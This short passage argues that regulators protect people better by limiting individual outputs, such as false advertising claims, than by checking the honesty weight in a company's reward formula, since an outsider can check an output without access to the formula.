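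Regulators can set limits on behalf of people who have no other say. Limits on individual outputs work better for this than weights, because an outsider can check whether an advertisement makes a false claim without access to the company's reward formula. A regulator would need that access to check that a company gives honesty a weight of 0.4, and would still not know how many false advertisements the company's readers see.
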